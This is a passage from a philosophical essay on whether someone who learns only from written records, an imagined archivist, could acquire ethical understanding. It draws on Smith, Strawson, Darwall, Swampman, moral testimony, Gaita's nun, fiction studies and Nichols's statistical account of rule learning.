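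Around 1990 the brothers applied this to ethics. In their example, a child who has learned never to lie tells a killer where a friend is. The friend dies, and the child feels guilty and adopts a better maxim, never to lie except when the truth might get someone seriously hurt. With enough experience, an ethical expert tells the truth or lies as the situation requires, without consulting any maxim.

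The Dreyfuses thought that experts who try to state their rules fall back on ones they remember from training but no longer use. To find out how much an expert needs to calculate, they had the chess master Julio Kaplan play at five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard at about one a second. He still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. The test involved only one player, but it is good evidence that a strong player can choose good moves without much conscious calculation, though not that he couldn't have explained them afterwards.

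In *Intelligent Virtue* (2011), Julia Annas compares virtue to a skill and thinks that experts must be able to give reasons for what they do. On her account, an apprentice electrician can't just copy her teacher. She has to understand why the wires run as they do in order to work in a house with a different layout, so her teacher must be able to explain it. Annas doesn't think experts go over their reasons as they work, but she distinguishes virtue from a mindless routine, such as driving the same way to work every morning.

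This disagreement matters to the archivist because her best files contain verdicts with reasons. If the Dreyfuses are right, many of those reasons are beginners' rules and the experts never wrote down what made them experts, whereas Annas's view implies that the files contain much of that expertise. Annas's view seems to fit ethics better, if only because people ask for reasons when someone lets them down. A chess master doesn't have to justify his moves to his opponent, but a man who breaks a promise to lend his car owes the other person an explanation.

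Kasirzadeh and McGeer, in *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, are also closer to Annas. Following Gilbert Ryle, they distinguish habits, such as tying shoelaces, from skills, which they think include moral reasoning. People acquire both by trying something, getting feedback and adjusting what they do. Someone with a habit does much the same thing each time, whereas someone with a skill keeps learning and can cope with new circumstances. Kasirzadeh and McGeer think she can also explain what she is doing. In their terms, "habit" is a misleading word for what Aristotle wanted people to develop, which was the ability to judge new situations well.

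The emphasis on feedback makes it harder to compare ethics with crafts, because people who act wrongly don't always suffer for it. A chess player who blunders loses a piece, but a villager who breaks a promise and gets away with it may conclude that he chose well. The child in the Dreyfuses' story learns from the friend's death only because the child already regards it as terrible. A learner who doesn't respond this way needs other people to tell her when she has gone wrong.

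### The islander without a mirror

Adam Smith, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), imagined someone who had grown up without any communication with other people. This person could no more think about the merits of his own character than about the beauty of his own face, because he would have no mirror for either. He would think about the things that pleased or hurt him, but hardly ever about his own feelings towards them. According to Essential Scholars (2022), he could like or dislike things but would never think that he had acted unjustly.

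Adam Smith compared other people's faces and behaviour to a mirror in which we see our own conduct. He thought that we begin by judging other people and then discover that they judge us just as freely. We become anxious to know whether we deserve what they think of us, so we try to see our conduct as they would. Each of us in effect becomes two people, one who acts and one who judges. The judge takes the point of view of an imagined observer who is fair and well informed, whom Smith called the impartial spectator. On this view, a person can judge her own conduct only by looking at it through someone else's eyes, and she would never think of doing this if nobody had ever looked at her.

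Adam Smith probably exaggerated when he said that a person who grew up alone could no more judge his own character than his own face. Such a person could see his face in a pond, and if he ate all his nuts in October, he could think badly of his greed in February. But regretting that he ran out of food is different from regretting that he treated somebody badly, and he has nobody to treat badly, except any animals he keeps.

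The archivist is much better off, since she has read thousands of descriptions of how people react to one another. Smith also thought that an adult's conscience can work without anyone reacting. People take comfort in having deserved praise that they will never get, and someone who has done wrong can feel ashamed even if he is certain that nobody will find out. Undeserved praise gives a sensible person little pleasure. Smith's example is a woman who wears make-up and is complimented on her complexion. A mature person therefore wants to deserve approval, and she judges whether she does by imagining what a well-informed spectator would feel.

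Smith even thought that watching others could correct a person's view of himself. Later in the book, he says that people deceive themselves about their own conduct, especially when they are angry. An enraged man may think that killing his enemy would be small compensation for the injury, but he holds back because of a general rule he formed after seeing how horrible such revenge looks when others take it. An archive could contain many examples of such revenge, along with what people thought of it.

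But the archivist would still have to notice when her own conduct resembles a case in her files. Suppose the library roof leaks and she leaves it for months because she is enjoying her reading, so that some records others will need rot. She knows what the neighbours thought of Ann, who went fishing while Ben's grain got wet. She may see that she has behaved like Ann, or she may congratulate herself on reading so conscientiously. A neighbour would have told her, so she would not have had to think of the comparison herself.

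It is also uncertain whether she would mind imagined disapproval. Smith held that nature gives people an original desire to please others and an original aversion to offending them, so she wouldn't need to learn these from the village. He mentions men who gave up their lives for fame they would never enjoy, which suggests that imagined approval can be a powerful motive. But those men had grown up among people who praised and criticised them, so we can't infer from their example whether imagined disapproval would trouble someone who had never met with the real thing.

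### Answering to other people

Strawson (1962), in *Freedom and Resentment*, was interested in what changes when a person owes others an account of her conduct, rather than only judging it herself. His main question was whether blame makes sense if causes determine everything people do, and he approached it by describing how people ordinarily treat each other. If someone treads on your hand while trying to help you, it may hurt just as much as if he did it out of contempt, but you won't resent it in the same way. You can excuse him because he didn't mean to do it and still treat him as a responsible person, but if he is only a child, you may instead take what Strawson called the objective attitude and think about training him.

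Strawson says you can fight or negotiate with someone you regard this way, but you can't quarrel or reason with him. People sometimes take the same attitude towards normal adults, out of curiosity or to escape the strains of involvement. They can't keep it up for long, though the archivist seems to have done so all her life.

That may be unfair to her, because she may be indignant at Ann on Ben's behalf. Strawson thinks such indignation is closely related to resentment, and to the guilt and obligation people feel about their own conduct. He thinks that anyone who had fully developed one of these kinds of feeling without a trace of the others would be far below or far above ordinary humanity. So if the archivist gets angry about Ben's grain, she probably has some capacity for resentment and guilt too. Strawson says that all these attitudes have "common roots in our human nature and our membership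 of human communities". Like McDowell's similar phrase, this combines something the archivist has, human nature, with something she lacks, membership of a community. Strawson doesn't say how much each contributes.

Strawson comes closest to an account of learning when he discusses children. Parents have to treat a small child partly as someone to train and partly as someone to hold responsible, and the balance shifts as the child grows. In Strawson's words, "rehearsals" gradually turn into "true performances". If a mother demands an apology from a boy who doesn't quite understand what one is, he may learn by having to make it. This is a plausible description of how children become accountable, but Strawson doesn't argue that it is the only possible way.

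Stephen Darwall (2007), in *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, summarizes the theory he set out in a book the year before. In his example, someone is standing on your foot. You could get him to move by making him feel sorry for you, perhaps just by whimpering. He would then see your pain as a bad thing that anyone who can stop it has reason to stop. Or you could demand that he move. He can accept the demand as a reason only if he accepts that you have the authority to make it, and that you will have grounds for complaint if he doesn't move. Darwall calls this a second-personal reason, because it depends on what one person may demand of another.

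Darwall then imagines a man who carefully avoids stepping on people's feet because he accepts a strict rule against it, but who denies that he is answerable to anyone for keeping it. Darwall thinks this man can't regard himself as morally obliged to do so, however seriously he takes the rule, because moral obligations are what others have the authority to demand of us. By contrast, you shouldn't believe things that contradict your own premises, but normally nobody has the standing to demand that you don't. Like this man, the archivist could learn never to break a promise and still not grasp that Ben was entitled to complain when Ann broke hers.

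Darwall's account of obligation would need a further premise to show that she has to leave her library, namely that only someone who has made or faced demands can understand the authority behind them. Both the account and the premise are open to question. *Rights and the second-person standpoint* finds a paradox in the account. Darwall holds that a demand gives people a reason they would not otherwise have had, and that all moral obligation works in this way. But if the man standing on your foot had no obligation to move until you complained, he could have stood on the foot of someone asleep without doing wrong. If he already had an obligation, your complaint only reminded him of it and did not give him a new reason.

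Darwall can reply that obligations depend on what people have the authority to demand, whether or not they demand it, and that people keep this authority while asleep. This is a good reply, but it makes actual demands less important. If obligations can exist without anyone voicing them, it is less obvious that a person has to hear demands to understand obligations.

The further premise is doubtful too. Darwall argues that premises about what is good or desirable can't entail a conclusion about obligation unless they already contain second-personal ideas. So the archivist couldn't deduce what Ann owed Ben from the spoiled grain alone. But her files can also record that Ben demanded an explanation and that the neighbours thought he was entitled to one. A review of Darwall's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews discusses a private whose sergeant orders him to do push-ups. If the order is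 valid and he ignores it, he not only makes a mistake but in some sense wrongs the sergeant. Many people who have never been in an army can follow this. But they have all faced demands from parents or someone like them, so the example doesn't show that a person who had never faced any demand could follow it.

Demands may still be a very good way to teach someone. Kasirzadeh and McGeer quote Adam Smith's remark that people who take revenge often mainly want the offender to realise what he owed them. Someone who resents what you did is complaining about that particular act, and may keep complaining until you see the point or convince her that you had a good excuse. McGeer (2014) reads Strawson as defending the practice of holding people responsible partly by appeal to its consequences, which is surprising because he objected to philosophers who defended blame only as a useful way of regulating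 behaviour. Someone who learns only from an archive hears no such complaints, so she may go on making the same mistake for years. That is a reason to expect people to learn faster in company, but it doesn't show that they could never learn without it.

### A decent adult with no past

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson described a case that helps distinguish how people acquire an ability from what the ability is. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp. It destroys Davidson, who is standing nearby, and by coincidence turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, greets Davidson's friends and goes home to write philosophy.

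Suppose this happens to the villager, who has grown up to be a decent man. His copy has never kept a promise, seen a disapproving face or answered a complaint. If the copy still has the villager's ethical capacity, taking part in social life was a cause of that capacity but isn't a component of it.

The copy mostly does seem to have it. He would give the same answer as the villager about the car, with the same explanation. He would enjoy sharing his lunch, and he would feel ashamed at the thought of cheating a friend, even if nobody could find out. If he trod on your foot, you could complain, and he would apologise and move. Strawson says we tend to take the objective attitude towards people who are deranged or who had peculiarly unfortunate formative circumstances. The copy isn't deranged, and he has had no formative circumstances.

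He would make some strange mistakes. He seems to remember promising to lend his car on Saturday, but he has never promised anyone anything. He is still annoyed about something his brother did to somebody else. But these are mistakes about what happened, which he could correct if someone told him about the lightning, and they don't show that he is a poor judge of what people owe each other.

Other people are part of accountability in a way that they aren't part of judgement, because nobody can be accountable without someone to answer to. On an empty planet, the copy would have everything else he needed to be accountable. He needs people who can hold him to account now, but they needn't be people he learned from.

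Kasirzadeh and McGeer accept that a physical duplicate of a skilled creature would have its skills. They point out that engineers can already do something similar by copying an artificial system trained by trial and error, since the copy doesn't need to repeat the training. But they think the duplicate gives a misleading picture of human abilities, which decline without practice. If the villager's copy moved into the archivist's library and saw nobody for ten years, he might get worse at judging people and apologise more awkwardly. Participation could therefore be necessary for keeping an ethical capacity, even if it isn't part of what the capacity is.

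Davidson would not have agreed that the copy could make moral judgements. He thought that Swampman would have no thoughts and mean nothing by his words, because what people mean depends on their past dealings with the things they talk about. He compared this to sunburn. Skin can be exactly like sunburned skin, but it isn't sunburned unless the sun burned it. Ruth Millikan, who thinks that mental states get their content from functions that evolution and learning gave them, reaches a similar conclusion about duplicates. If they are right, the copy can't judge that breaking a promise is wrong, but he also can't judge that two and two make four, so this is no reason to think that ethics in particular requires a social past.

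Davidson also held that nobody could have thoughts without having communicated with someone else. If so, an archivist who had never dealt with anybody could not learn ethics or even geometry by reading, so the argument is not specific to ethics.

Fischer and Ravizza's ownership condition supports a narrower objection, that the copy judges well but isn't yet accountable. On their view, someone comes to own the mechanism he acts on partly by seeing himself as a fair target of other people's reactions. That requires some history, though in a village it might not take long to acquire.

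Some of Aristotle's followers may object for a different reason, because they think virtue is an achievement and the copy has achieved nothing. Annas holds that we can't understand what virtue is without understanding how people acquire it. Even if that is true, someone might have a virtue without acquiring it in the usual way. A man who inherits a fortune is rich even though he did nothing to earn it. Similarly, the copy deserves no credit for his patience or honesty, but his neighbours would have as much reason to rely on them as they had to rely on the villager's.

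## What testimony, stories and witnessing can teach

Unlike the villager's copy, who got his ethics from a bolt of lightning, everyone else has to learn ethics. People believe many things about right and wrong on someone else's word, and philosophers call this relying on *moral testimony*. The archivist does it too when she reads that the neighbours thought Ann did wrong, and believes that Ann did wrong because they thought so.

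### Being told

In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), the philosopher Alison Hills describes Eleanor, who has always enjoyed meat but has come to see that eating it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them further, she asks a friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong. Eleanor believes her because she is normally reliable. Hills thinks that if the friend is right, Eleanor can know that eating meat is wrong, but she doesn't understand why.

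Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, explains moral understanding as a set of abilities. Suppose that Ann did wrong when she went fishing, and that the reason is that Ben had relied on her and sent another roofer away. In the right circumstances, someone who understands this can:

1. follow another person's explanation of why Ann did wrong;
2. explain it in her own words;
3. conclude that Ann did wrong when she hears how Ben relied on her;
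4. reach the right conclusion about a similar case from similar information;
5. give Ben's reliance as the reason when she hears that Ann did wrong;
6. give the right reason in a similar case when she hears the verdict.

Eleanor may have none of these abilities with meat. She couldn't say whether eating oysters is wrong too, because she doesn't know what makes eating beef wrong.

Paulina Sliwa (2012, *In defense of moral testimony*) thinks there is nothing generally wrong with relying on other people's moral advice. In one example, a couple planning their wedding wonder whether it would be fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more. They sensibly ask a friend, because they stand to gain from one answer and may not judge well themselves. Sliwa thinks Eleanor looks worse than the couple because the ethics of eating meat is so controversial. One friend's opinion doesn't settle it, just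 as one expert's opinion doesn't settle whether a disputed painting is a Monet.

This may explain why people disapprove of Eleanor, but it doesn't affect Hills's point about understanding. If everyone agreed that eating meat was wrong, Eleanor would have better grounds for her belief but still couldn't work out whether eating oysters was wrong. That is no reason for her to ignore her friend's testimony. The blog post *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) points out that testimony may be less than ideal without being bad, and that Eleanor wouldn't understand any more if she disregarded it.

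Sliwa also points out that people can pass on reasons along with verdicts. If I tell you that what you are about to do is wrong because it is cruel, you can learn from me both that it is wrong and why. Jones and Schroeter (2014) also defend this view in *Co-deliberation, Joint Decision, and Testimony about Reasons*. Hills doubts that being told the reasons is usually enough for understanding, because people generally have to practise to acquire an ability. Suppose a woman tells a baker that she will probably want a large cake on Friday. She doesn't promise anything, but he relies on her and buys the cream, and she never comes back. Someone who can recite why Ann wronged Ben may still not know whether this case is similar enough for the same reasons to apply.

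But the archivist can practise by covering up the neighbours' verdict and reasons, working out her own, and then comparing the two, as a student does with the answers at the back of a textbook. After a few thousand files she might be quite good at cases like the baker's. Hills (2019), in *Moral testimony*, distinguishes teaching by transmission, which gives the pupil second-hand knowledge, from teaching by propagation, which gives her first-hand knowledge. A file of verdicts with reasons could be used for either. So Hills's argument gives the archivist a reason to do more than believe what she reads, but it doesn't show that she needs to leave the library. The library is least helpful when she finds a reason the neighbours didn't mention. They may have missed it, or it may be a bad reason, and she can't ask them.

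### Relying on people who notice more

Taking part in social life doesn't guarantee that a person will notice what matters in it. Karen Jones (1999), in "Second-Hand Moral Knowledge", described a man called Peter who had lived in a cooperative house for two years. New members needed unanimous approval, and the women had rejected several men as sexist. Peter was sincerely opposed to sexism and racism, but he recognised only flagrant examples. Sometimes he saw the point once somebody explained it. When he didn't, he refused to take the women's word, and he eventually left because he thought the house was treating applicants unjustly. Jones thinks he should have believed the women.

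Eric Wiland (1999) objected that Peter might not have needed moral testimony. The women could have told him that an applicant treated men and women differently, and he could have applied his own principle that this is generally wrong. Jones replied that nearly all our norms for dealing with people differ for men and women, so Peter couldn't use this principle to pick out the sexists. She seems right, because Peter couldn't tell whether an applicant who hugs the women and shakes hands with the men is sexist or merely conventional.

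Peter has the motivation and the general principle, and he has met the same applicants as the women. The archivist may lack Peter's opportunities, but Peter's case is evidence that opportunities aren't enough. Sliwa suggests that what people notice depends partly on what has happened to them. Someone with many siblings may be quicker to spot unfairness than an only child, and a student from a minority group may be quicker to spot a racist remark. She adds that neither background guarantees good judgement.

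Sliwa compares this skill to reading X-rays. Trainees have to see a lot of them before they can distinguish signs of disease from harmless blotches, and they learn partly by asking a more experienced colleague about the difficult ones. On this view, if Peter trusted the women, he might gradually learn to see what they see. But a trainee who only heard "the Monday patient had pneumonia, the Tuesday patient didn't" would never learn to read an X-ray, because she has to see the picture that goes with each diagnosis. The archivist couldn't learn to recognise sexism from a file saying only that the house rejected an applicant for it. The file would have to include what he said, how he said it and to whom, and whoever wrote it might not have noticed these things.

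### Believing it and caring about it

Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, asks what would be wrong with using a phone app that reliably answered moral questions. He agrees that a person who used it might not understand the answers, but he thinks she would lack something even if she understood them.

Howell imagines a man called Urkel who knows moral theory thoroughly but has no moral intuitions, so no case ever strikes him as wrong. He learns from the app that causing unnecessary pain is bad. Once he has enough such answers, he can work out other moral truths, apply them to new cases and explain them for hours. Howell contrasts him with Ursula, who has no theories and isn't good at giving reasons, but reliably does the right thing and has the right feelings about it. Urkel meets most of Hills's requirements and Ursula meets few of them, yet Howell finds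 something admirable in Ursula that Urkel lacks.

Howell thinks Urkel's beliefs are cut off from the rest of his character, so nothing guarantees that he will have the feelings and motives a good person would have. If a friend who knows about opera tells you that *Aida* is a great work, you may believe her and still have no wish to hear it. Someone could likewise learn from the app that he ought to give money to the needy and feel no inclination to do it. Howell doesn't think that acting on such a belief is wrong, or even that it means acting for the wrong reason. A girl whose priest tells her that lying is wrong can then tell the truth because lying is wrong, not because the priest said so.

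Hills replies that other ways of forming moral beliefs don't guarantee moral motivation either. One person may "just see" that helping the needy is right and not care very much, while another may hear it from someone else and immediately want to help. Both clearly happen, so the interesting question is how often, and we can't learn that from invented characters.

In a later paper, *Changing Minds and Hearts*, Sliwa argues that words can change feelings as well as beliefs. Her example is Sara, who gave up a consulting job to look after two small children while her partner John works. Sara is exhausted and resents John wanting her attention when he comes home, but she feels guilty about this because she has been telling herself how lucky she is. A friend remarks that John isn't the only one working, since Sara works all day too. Sara hadn't thought of it like that. She now feels unappreciated,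 not just vaguely irritable, and no longer feels guilty about it.

Sliwa says that the friend has given Sara a *perspective*, a set of dispositions to notice some features of a situation, treat them as important, compare them with other things and respond to them emotionally. The example is convincing, and a good letter or magazine article might have done the same for Sara. But she was already tired and resentful, so her friend only had to show her what to make of those feelings. Urkel could learn from the same article that women in Sara's position deserve recognition, and he might remain as unmoved as before. Sliwa herself, in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, criticises Hills's list of abilities because it can't explain why first-personal experience matters for moral understanding.

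### The nun on the ward

People can also learn by watching others, without being told anything. In *A Common Humanity*, the philosopher Raimond Gaita describes working as an assistant in a Melbourne psychiatric ward at seventeen. The doctors considered the patients incurable, and some of the staff treated them brutishly. The patients' friends and families had long since stopped visiting. Gaita enormously admired a few psychiatrists who worked devotedly to improve the patients' conditions and spoke of their inalienable dignity. One day a nun came to the ward. At first he noticed only how lively she was, but when she talked to the patients, everything about her manner showed that she regarded them as her equals. Next to her, even the psychiatrists he admired seemed condescending, and he realised that he had been too.

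Gaita would have said that the patients were his equals, as the psychiatrists had already told him, but the nun made him see that he hadn't really believed it. Cordner's *Raimond Gaita's Nun and Unconditional Love* describes how the experience shaped almost everything Gaita later wrote in moral philosophy, including his idea of an absolute value connected with the power of love. Cordner finds much of this compelling, though he is puzzled by some of Gaita's attempts to say what the nun's conduct meant.

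Many people have learned about the nun's conduct from Gaita's description, which would be odd if her conduct conveyed something that no description could. They learn that a person can sincerely profess equality and still talk down to people, but they don't hear her voice. A reader may start to suspect that he is condescending to his elderly neighbour and still be no better at hearing it when he does it. Gaita had heard two ways of speaking to the same patients on the same ward, so he had the evidence as well as the conclusion.

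A film of the nun's visit could have preserved most of that, so the difference is mostly between a written record and one with pictures and sound, and being present matters less than it first appears. But a stranger watching the film would lack Gaita's experience of working on the ward. Gaita could compare the nun's manner with how he had spoken to the same people that morning. He only witnessed her visit, but he had already taken part in the life of the ward, which may be why what he saw made him think about himself.

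It is harder to say whether the nun's manner was evidence that the patients were Gaita's equals. A courtier's reverence can make an ordinary king seem majestic. A good actress could have copied the nun's tone while feeling nothing, and Gaita would have been just as impressed. In Heyes's terms, he would still have been learning *from* somebody, because the actress would have had to get the tone from someone who knew how to talk to the patients. But being moved by how one person treats another doesn't show that the treatment is right. Gaita needed such proof less than most people would, because he already believed the patients were his equals.

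### Looking again without meeting again

Iris Murdoch's essay "The Idea of Perfection" (1964) gives an example of learning without any new contact with other people. A mother, M, thinks her son has married beneath him. She finds her daughter-in-law, D, good-hearted but unpolished, too familiar, sometimes rude and tiresomely childish. M is very correct and behaves beautifully to D, so nobody can tell what she thinks. Murdoch then supposes that the young couple have emigrated, or that D has died, so whatever happens next must happen in M's mind.

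M reflects that she is old-fashioned, perhaps snobbish, and certainly jealous, and decides to look again. Gradually she comes to think that D is refreshingly simple rather than vulgar, and delightfully youthful rather than childish. Murdoch thinks that M has been morally active all this time, although her outward behaviour hasn't changed. Murdoch meant the example to count against philosophers who thought that morality consists only of choices and the acts that follow from them.

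If Murdoch is right, a person can learn something about ethics while thinking on her own, but it is much less clear that someone who had always been alone could do so. M draws on a lifetime of dealing with people, although none of it needs to be recent. She has met D and remembers her voice and manners. She learned words like "vulgar" and "spontaneous" from people who used them to describe one another. She also knows that she is inclined to be jealous and snobbish, and people seldom discover such traits in themselves unless somebody reacts to them.

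The archivist could try something similar. After years of thinking badly of Ann, she might wonder whether she has been too hard on her, go back to the file and notice that Ann's father had died that week. But she would have trouble telling whether her new opinion was better than the old one or just kinder. Murdoch admits that M could also be deceiving herself, perhaps because she loves her son and wants to think well of his wife. If D came to stay for a fortnight, M would have a chance to find out, but with D dead or abroad, she has only her memories, which misled her before.

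### Whether novels make people better at this

Martha Nussbaum argued in *Love's Knowledge* (1990) that novels train this kind of attention. One of her main examples is Henry James's *The Golden Bowl*, in which Maggie Verver and her father Adam are so devoted to each other that it threatens both their marriages. In one scene Adam sees that he has to let her go, and he pictures her as a creature floating in a warm, shining sea. Nussbaum thinks that saying only that he recognised his daughter had grown up would leave out most of what he achieved, which was to see her freedom as lovely when he might have resented it. On her view, a reader who follows the scene closely exercises the same ability. Jealousy and self-interest are also less likely to distort what the reader sees than if she were in the situation herself, because it isn't her own life.

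The philosopher Gregory Currie asked, in a 2013 newspaper essay and later in *Imagining and Knowing* (2020), what evidence there is for claims like this. Thoughtful people may read more novels without becoming more thoughtful as a result. He also doubts that novelists understand people as well as their admirers assume. A novelist can get psychology wrong and still succeed if readers find it convincing, and readers who absorb the mistakes may become more confident and less accurate. This is a serious worry for the archivist, who might learn only how people behave in novels if she read nothing else.

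Later in 2013, the psychologists David Comer Kidd and Emanuele Castano published five experiments in *Science* that seemed to provide some of the missing evidence. In the first, 86 people read either literary fiction, such as a story by Chekhov, or a magazine article on a subject such as the history of the potato. They then looked at 36 photographs of people's eyes and chose the word that best described what each person was feeling. Those who had read fiction got about two more right on average. The other experiments compared literary fiction with popular fiction or with reading nothing, and the readers of literary fiction mostly did better.

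Other researchers couldn't reproduce this result. In 2016, Maria Eugenia Panero and colleagues combined attempts by three research groups, with 792 participants, and found no benefit from reading a literary passage. Kidd and Castano objected that some participants had not read the texts properly. In 2018, Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated the first experiment with about 700 people and also found no effect, as part of a project to check social science results from *Nature* and *Science*.

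Estimates that pool many experiments suggest that reading fiction may have a small benefit. David Dodell-Feder and Diana Tamir combined 14 studies in 2018 and found that it improved performance on tests of social understanding by about 0.15 standard deviations. If that is right, an average person who has just read some fiction will do better than about 56 per cent of people who haven't, compared with 50 per cent if reading had no effect. Lena Wimmer, Currie and colleagues pooled 70 studies of various mental abilities in 2024 and put the average benefit at 0.14, with the clearest gains in empathy and understanding other minds. They also found that the amount of fiction people had read over their lives was more closely related to verbal ability than to empathy.

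These experiments are weak evidence about whether novels teach ethics. Even a large effect would have shown only that readers were better at recognising feelings, a skill as useful for swindling people as for caring for them. Nussbaum was also writing about years of careful reading rather than ten minutes of Chekhov, and nobody has tested the effects of that in a randomised trial. Currie's request for evidence that novels make people morally better is still reasonable, and nobody has met it.

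### Which records teach reasons

A scene from Jane Austen's *Emma* shows that what we can learn from a record depends on what it contains. At a picnic on Box Hill, Emma makes a clever joke about how much Miss Bates talks. Miss Bates blushes and says that she must try to hold her tongue. Later Mr Knightley tells Emma that it was badly done. He says he wouldn't have quarrelled with Emma if Miss Bates were rich, but Miss Bates is poor and likely to get poorer, and others will treat her as they see Emma treat her.

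A record of choices and outcomes would show that Emma made a joke and Miss Bates went quiet. The archivist might conclude that jokes make people quiet. She would learn from a bare verdict that Emma did wrong, and if she trusted it, she could avoid making that joke to that woman. She still would not know whether it was wrong to tease Mr Knightley. A very large collection of verdicts could help if it described the cases in detail, because she could compare jokes about rich people with jokes about poor ones and see where the verdicts changed. But she would have to guess which differences to look at, because she could not learn this from any single entry.

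Knightley tells her directly why the joke was wrong. By saying that it would have been different if Miss Bates were rich, he gives her a second case to compare with the first. She can then ask about a rich man who is lonely, or a poor man who enjoys being teased. This kind of record is the most likely to give her moral understanding in Hills's sense, provided she practises on new cases and already has some idea why being poor and dependent would make a joke hurt more. If she were like Urkel, the explanation would help her predict what Knightley would say about other jokes, but it would not make her mind any of them.

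The novel adds the scene itself, with Emma's joke before Knightley's rebuke. Many readers find the joke funny, so when Knightley explains what was wrong with it, they have to reconsider their own reaction as well as Emma's behaviour, which is close to what happened to Gaita on the ward. They wouldn't have to do this if they read a summary that began with the verdict. Still, Emma didn't understand what she had done until Knightley told her, even though she had known Miss Bates all her life and could see her blush.

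## Formal models of learning values from observed choices

Mr Knightley explains one joke to a grown woman. Small children rarely get explanations like that, yet by about three they have some grasp of fine moral distinctions that nobody has pointed out to them. Some researchers conclude that much of morality must be innate. Others have built mathematical models of learners to find out how much someone could work out from a few examples of wrongdoing, or from people's choices alone. These models give an idea of what the archivist could learn from her files if she reasoned perfectly.

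### Whether children hear enough

Philosophers often illustrate fine moral distinctions with a runaway trolley that is about to kill five workers. In Switch, you can divert it onto a sidetrack, killing one worker. In Footbridge, you can stop it only by pushing a large man off a bridge into its path. Most people would divert the trolley but wouldn't push the man. One explanation is the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than to cause the same harm as a side effect. Few people who answer this way could state the doctrine, and hardly any parents teach it.

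In *Elements of Moral Cognition* (2011), John Mikhail attributes such judgements to a "moral grammar", a complex and largely unconscious system of rules, concepts and principles. He took the idea from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who argued that children hear too little language to learn its grammar without innate help. Mikhail and the philosopher Susan Dwyer make the same argument about morality. In *Rational learners and parochial norms*, Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) accept much of the evidence for it. They cite an analysis of recorded conversations, which found that parents seldom stated moral rules to young children and, when they did, mostly said things like "no!" or "don't!". Parents also rarely mention what a rule does not forbid.

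A girl whose parents tell her off for breaking a promise to her brother could conclude that she mustn't break her promises, or that she must minimise the number of broken promises in the world. The second rule would sometimes require her to break her own promise to stop two other people from breaking theirs. The scolding fits both rules, and her parents will probably never tell her that the second is wrong. Most people still end up with something like the first.

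### A suspicious coincidence

The philosopher Shaun Nichols thinks children can learn moral rules by statistical inference. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016) based their account on the *size principle*, which psychologists had already used to explain how children learn words. According to this principle, when two hypotheses fit the examples and one covers only part of what the other covers, each further example that fits the narrower hypothesis makes it more probable relative to the broader one.

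May (2023), in his *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, illustrates this with dice. A friend on the phone has dice with six to ten sides. She picks one at random and rolls it twelve times, and every number is below six. Any of the dice could produce those rolls, but it would be a strange coincidence if she were rolling the ten-sided one. The six-sided die is (10/6)¹², or about 460, times as likely as the ten-sided die to produce that exact series of numbers.

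The same arithmetic works for the girl. Suppose the narrow rule, against breaking your own promises, covers four kinds of situation, and the wide rule covers those four plus four more in which you let somebody else break a promise. She hears of five violations, and in all of them someone broke his own promise. Each kind of violation has a 1 in 4 chance of coming up each time if the narrow rule is right, and a 1 in 8 chance if the wide rule is right. The probability of her five examples is therefore (1/4)⁵ under the narrow rule and (1/8)⁵ under the wide one, which makes them 2⁵, or 32, times as probable under the narrow rule.

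If she began by thinking the two rules equally likely, she should now think the narrow one 32 times as likely. If she began by thinking the wide one eight times as likely, the odds are now 4 to 1 in favour of the narrow one. One case of people blaming someone for letting another person break a promise would rule out the narrow rule. Nichols explains double effect in a similar way. Someone might knowingly make a classmate cry to create a diversion, or as a side effect of setting off a fire alarm. A child who hears only about cases like the diversion has reason to think the rule is about harming people on purpose.

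This is a clever reply to Mikhail and Dwyer, because it means a child can learn from what her parents leave out. But the calculation assumes the examples are drawn at random from everything the rule forbids. The girl's parents may mention only her own broken promises because she is the one they are raising. They would then say much the same whichever rule they held, and her five examples would favour neither. Similarly, the archivist needs to know how the village decided what to file before she concludes anything from the absence of a certain kind of case.

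People seem to draw narrow conclusions. A blog post, *Learning social rules* (2016), describes experiments by Nichols and his colleagues in which participants saw examples of someone breaking a rule by causing a certain outcome. They extended the rule to other acts that caused such outcomes, but not to failures to prevent them. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, report that a single example was enough. The size principle alone can't explain such fast learning, since one example would take the girl only from even odds to 2 to 1.

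Ayars and Nichols suggest that people have learned from earlier rules what to expect of new ones. Most of the rules anyone learns are about what people do, not what they allow to happen, so it is reasonable to expect the same of the next one. The philosopher Nelson Goodman called this kind of generalisation an overhypothesis. For example, someone who has opened several bags of marbles and found only one colour in each needs to see just one marble from the next bag to predict the colour of the rest. The suggestion is plausible, but people who already know hundreds of rules would behave the same way if the expectation were innate.

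Partington and colleagues tested the size principle more directly by varying how unlikely it was that all the examples would come from one group. They showed 480 adults an island with about a hundred creatures, called either Hibbles or Glerks. About a third of each group wore ribbons. The participants learned that four ribbon-wearers, all from the same group, were breaking a rule, and then said whether a ribbon-wearer from the other group was breaking it too. The share who thought the rule applied to the other group was 28 per cent when the four came from a group that made up a fifth of the population, and 48 per cent when their group made up four fifths.

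The difference is in the predicted direction but small. With even starting odds, four examples from the small group should favour the narrow rule by 5⁴, or 625 to 1, and four from the large group by only about 2.4 to 1. Participants gave the coincidence much less weight than an ideal learner would, and Partington and colleagues think they may have been biased towards rules that apply to everyone. Among the 120 children the researchers also tested, seven- and eight-year-olds took account of group size, but five- and six-year-olds mostly applied the rule to everyone regardless. This is awkward for the theory, which is meant to explain how children much younger than these learn such distinctions.

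Nichols also assumes that the learner already has several concepts. The girl can't compare the two rules unless she can tell doing from allowing, and she can't learn about double effect unless she understands intention. She also needs some idea of what it means for an act to be wrong. So his argument doesn't show that a learner could begin with nothing, though it is better evidence that she doesn't need to be born with the particular rules. Even there, he has mostly explained rules that are narrower than they might have been. As May points out, people often wrong each other by failing to do things, such as paying a debt or remembering a birthday, and a complete theory would have to explain how we learn that these failures are wrong too.

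### What the statistics leave to other people

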